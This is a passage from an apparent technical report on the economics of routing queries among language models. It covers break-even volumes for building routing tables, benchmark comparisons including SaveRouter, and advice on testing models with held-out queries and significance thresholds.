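break-even volume = cost of building the table / saving per query.

The saving is the price of using the best single model minus the price of using the router at the same quality. If the router never matches that model's quality, or never costs less, the table never pays for itself. The paper applies the formula to seven ordinary routers, which learn from a complete table of every model's results on the training queries, and to its own SaveRouter. SaveRouter runs only four models on each training query, choosing those that have done well on similar queries or that it has rarely tried.

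| Benchmark | Ordinary routers that never pay back | Queries needed by the quickest ordinary router | Queries needed by SaveRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMRouterBench | 0 of 7 | 11,500 | 5,300 |
| MMR-Bench | 5 of 7 | 34,100 | 18,200 |
| RouterBench | 3 of 7 | 326,400 | 42,600 |
| MixInstruct | 4 of 7 | 11.6 million | 1.2 million |

Savings vary far more between benchmarks than between routing methods. On MixInstruct, the best single model is so hard to beat on cost that even SaveRouter saves only 6% per query, and a saving that small takes a very long time to cover any upfront cost.

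These volumes are probably too low. For each router, Lai, Bian and colleagues use the test queries to pick the cheapest setting that matched the best single model, but nobody could know that setting in advance. They had more than 200 settings to choose from for SaveRouter and 30 for one of its rivals. The building cost covers only running the models, not training the router or paying anyone to mark the answers.

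Buying fewer answers still makes sense. On LLMRouterBench, two of the ordinary routers reached 99% of their full accuracy, one with 30% of the table and the other with 60%. Picking four models per query at random recovered its cost after 3,800 queries, even sooner than SaveRouter's selection, but saved less on each query. By the reported figures, SaveRouter saves more overall after roughly 22,000 queries, so the better choice depends on how many queries the router will handle before the models change.

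### A break-even volume in dollars

Lee's test of fourteen models, described earlier, has the prices needed for an example. One pass with every model on 294 questions cost $52. Opus 5 alone cost $7.69 and the task table $3.33, so the table saved $4.36, or 1.48 cents per question. The break-even volume is 52 / 0.0148, or about 3,500 questions. It grows quickly under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of building | Saving per query | Break-even volume |
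|---|---|---|---|
| One run, a program marks the answers | $52 | 1.48 cents | about 3,500 |
| Two runs, a program marks the answers | $104 | 1.48 cents | about 7,000 |
| One run, and each routing decision costs 1 cent | $52 | 0.48 cents | about 10,800 |
| One run, people mark the answers at $1 each | $4,168 | 1.48 cents | about 281,000 |

Kumar and Saminathan assumed the one-cent fee for two of their routers rather than measuring it. The last row matters most for work with no answer key, such as summaries and letters. If the models in the pool last three months, an office would have to send about 3,100 queries a day to recover the cost of human marking. Having people mark only four models' answers to each question would cut the total to about 80,000 queries, if the savings stayed the same.

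The answer also depends on what the office would otherwise have used. Gemini 3.7 Flash got one fewer question right than Opus 5, and its list price is 15% of Opus 5's. If it used about as many tokens as Opus 5, it would have cost about $1.15 for the 294 questions. That is less than the task table cost, so the table could never pay for itself through lower bills. The reason to use the table would then be its 18 additional right answers, at about 12 cents each, and some of those may be due to luck.

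### Choosing a model in practice

An office choosing a model can start with its own queries. One or two hundred real ones for each task type, with answers or marking rules that have never been online, are more useful than a larger public benchmark. The office should set aside half of them and not look at the results on that half until the end. It should test every candidate with the prompt, software and length limit that the finished application will use, because each of these can change which model does best.

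Each model should answer every query at least twice, preferably three times. To compare two models, count the queries on which one was right in more runs than the other. If model A wins b of these and model B wins c, the difference is probably real when

|b − c| > 2√(b + c).

Suppose two models differ on 30 of 200 queries. A lead of 18 to 12 could easily be luck, while 21 to 9 just passes a threshold of 2 standard errors. When a leader has nine rivals, the threshold should rise to about 2.8, because each comparison is another chance for a fluke. The results then give each model a range of possible ranks, as in the rankings from human votes.

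This test also needs a large sample to detect a small lead. If two models differ on 15% of queries, an observed lead of two percentage points needs about 1,500 queries to pass, and even then a true lead of two points would pass only about half the time. Few offices will mark that many answers for each task. When the test can't separate the leading models, the office loses little by choosing the cheapest or fastest.

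The next step is to build a task table from the first half of the queries and compare it with the best single model from that half on the held-out queries. If the two score about the same, the single model is simpler to run. A router is worth considering only if it beats the task table on the held-out queries, either in accuracy or in cost at equal accuracy. It should also beat a random assignment that uses each model equally often, and its savings should cover the cost of its records at the office's actual volume. For agents, the comparison has to include whole jobs and their total cost, including charges for stored context.

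When a developer releases a new model, only that model has to answer the stored queries. With 200 queries and three runs of each, that is 600 answers, which is cheap if a program can mark them. The office should replace some of the queries from time to time, because choosing repeatedly with the same set gradually favours models that happen to suit it.
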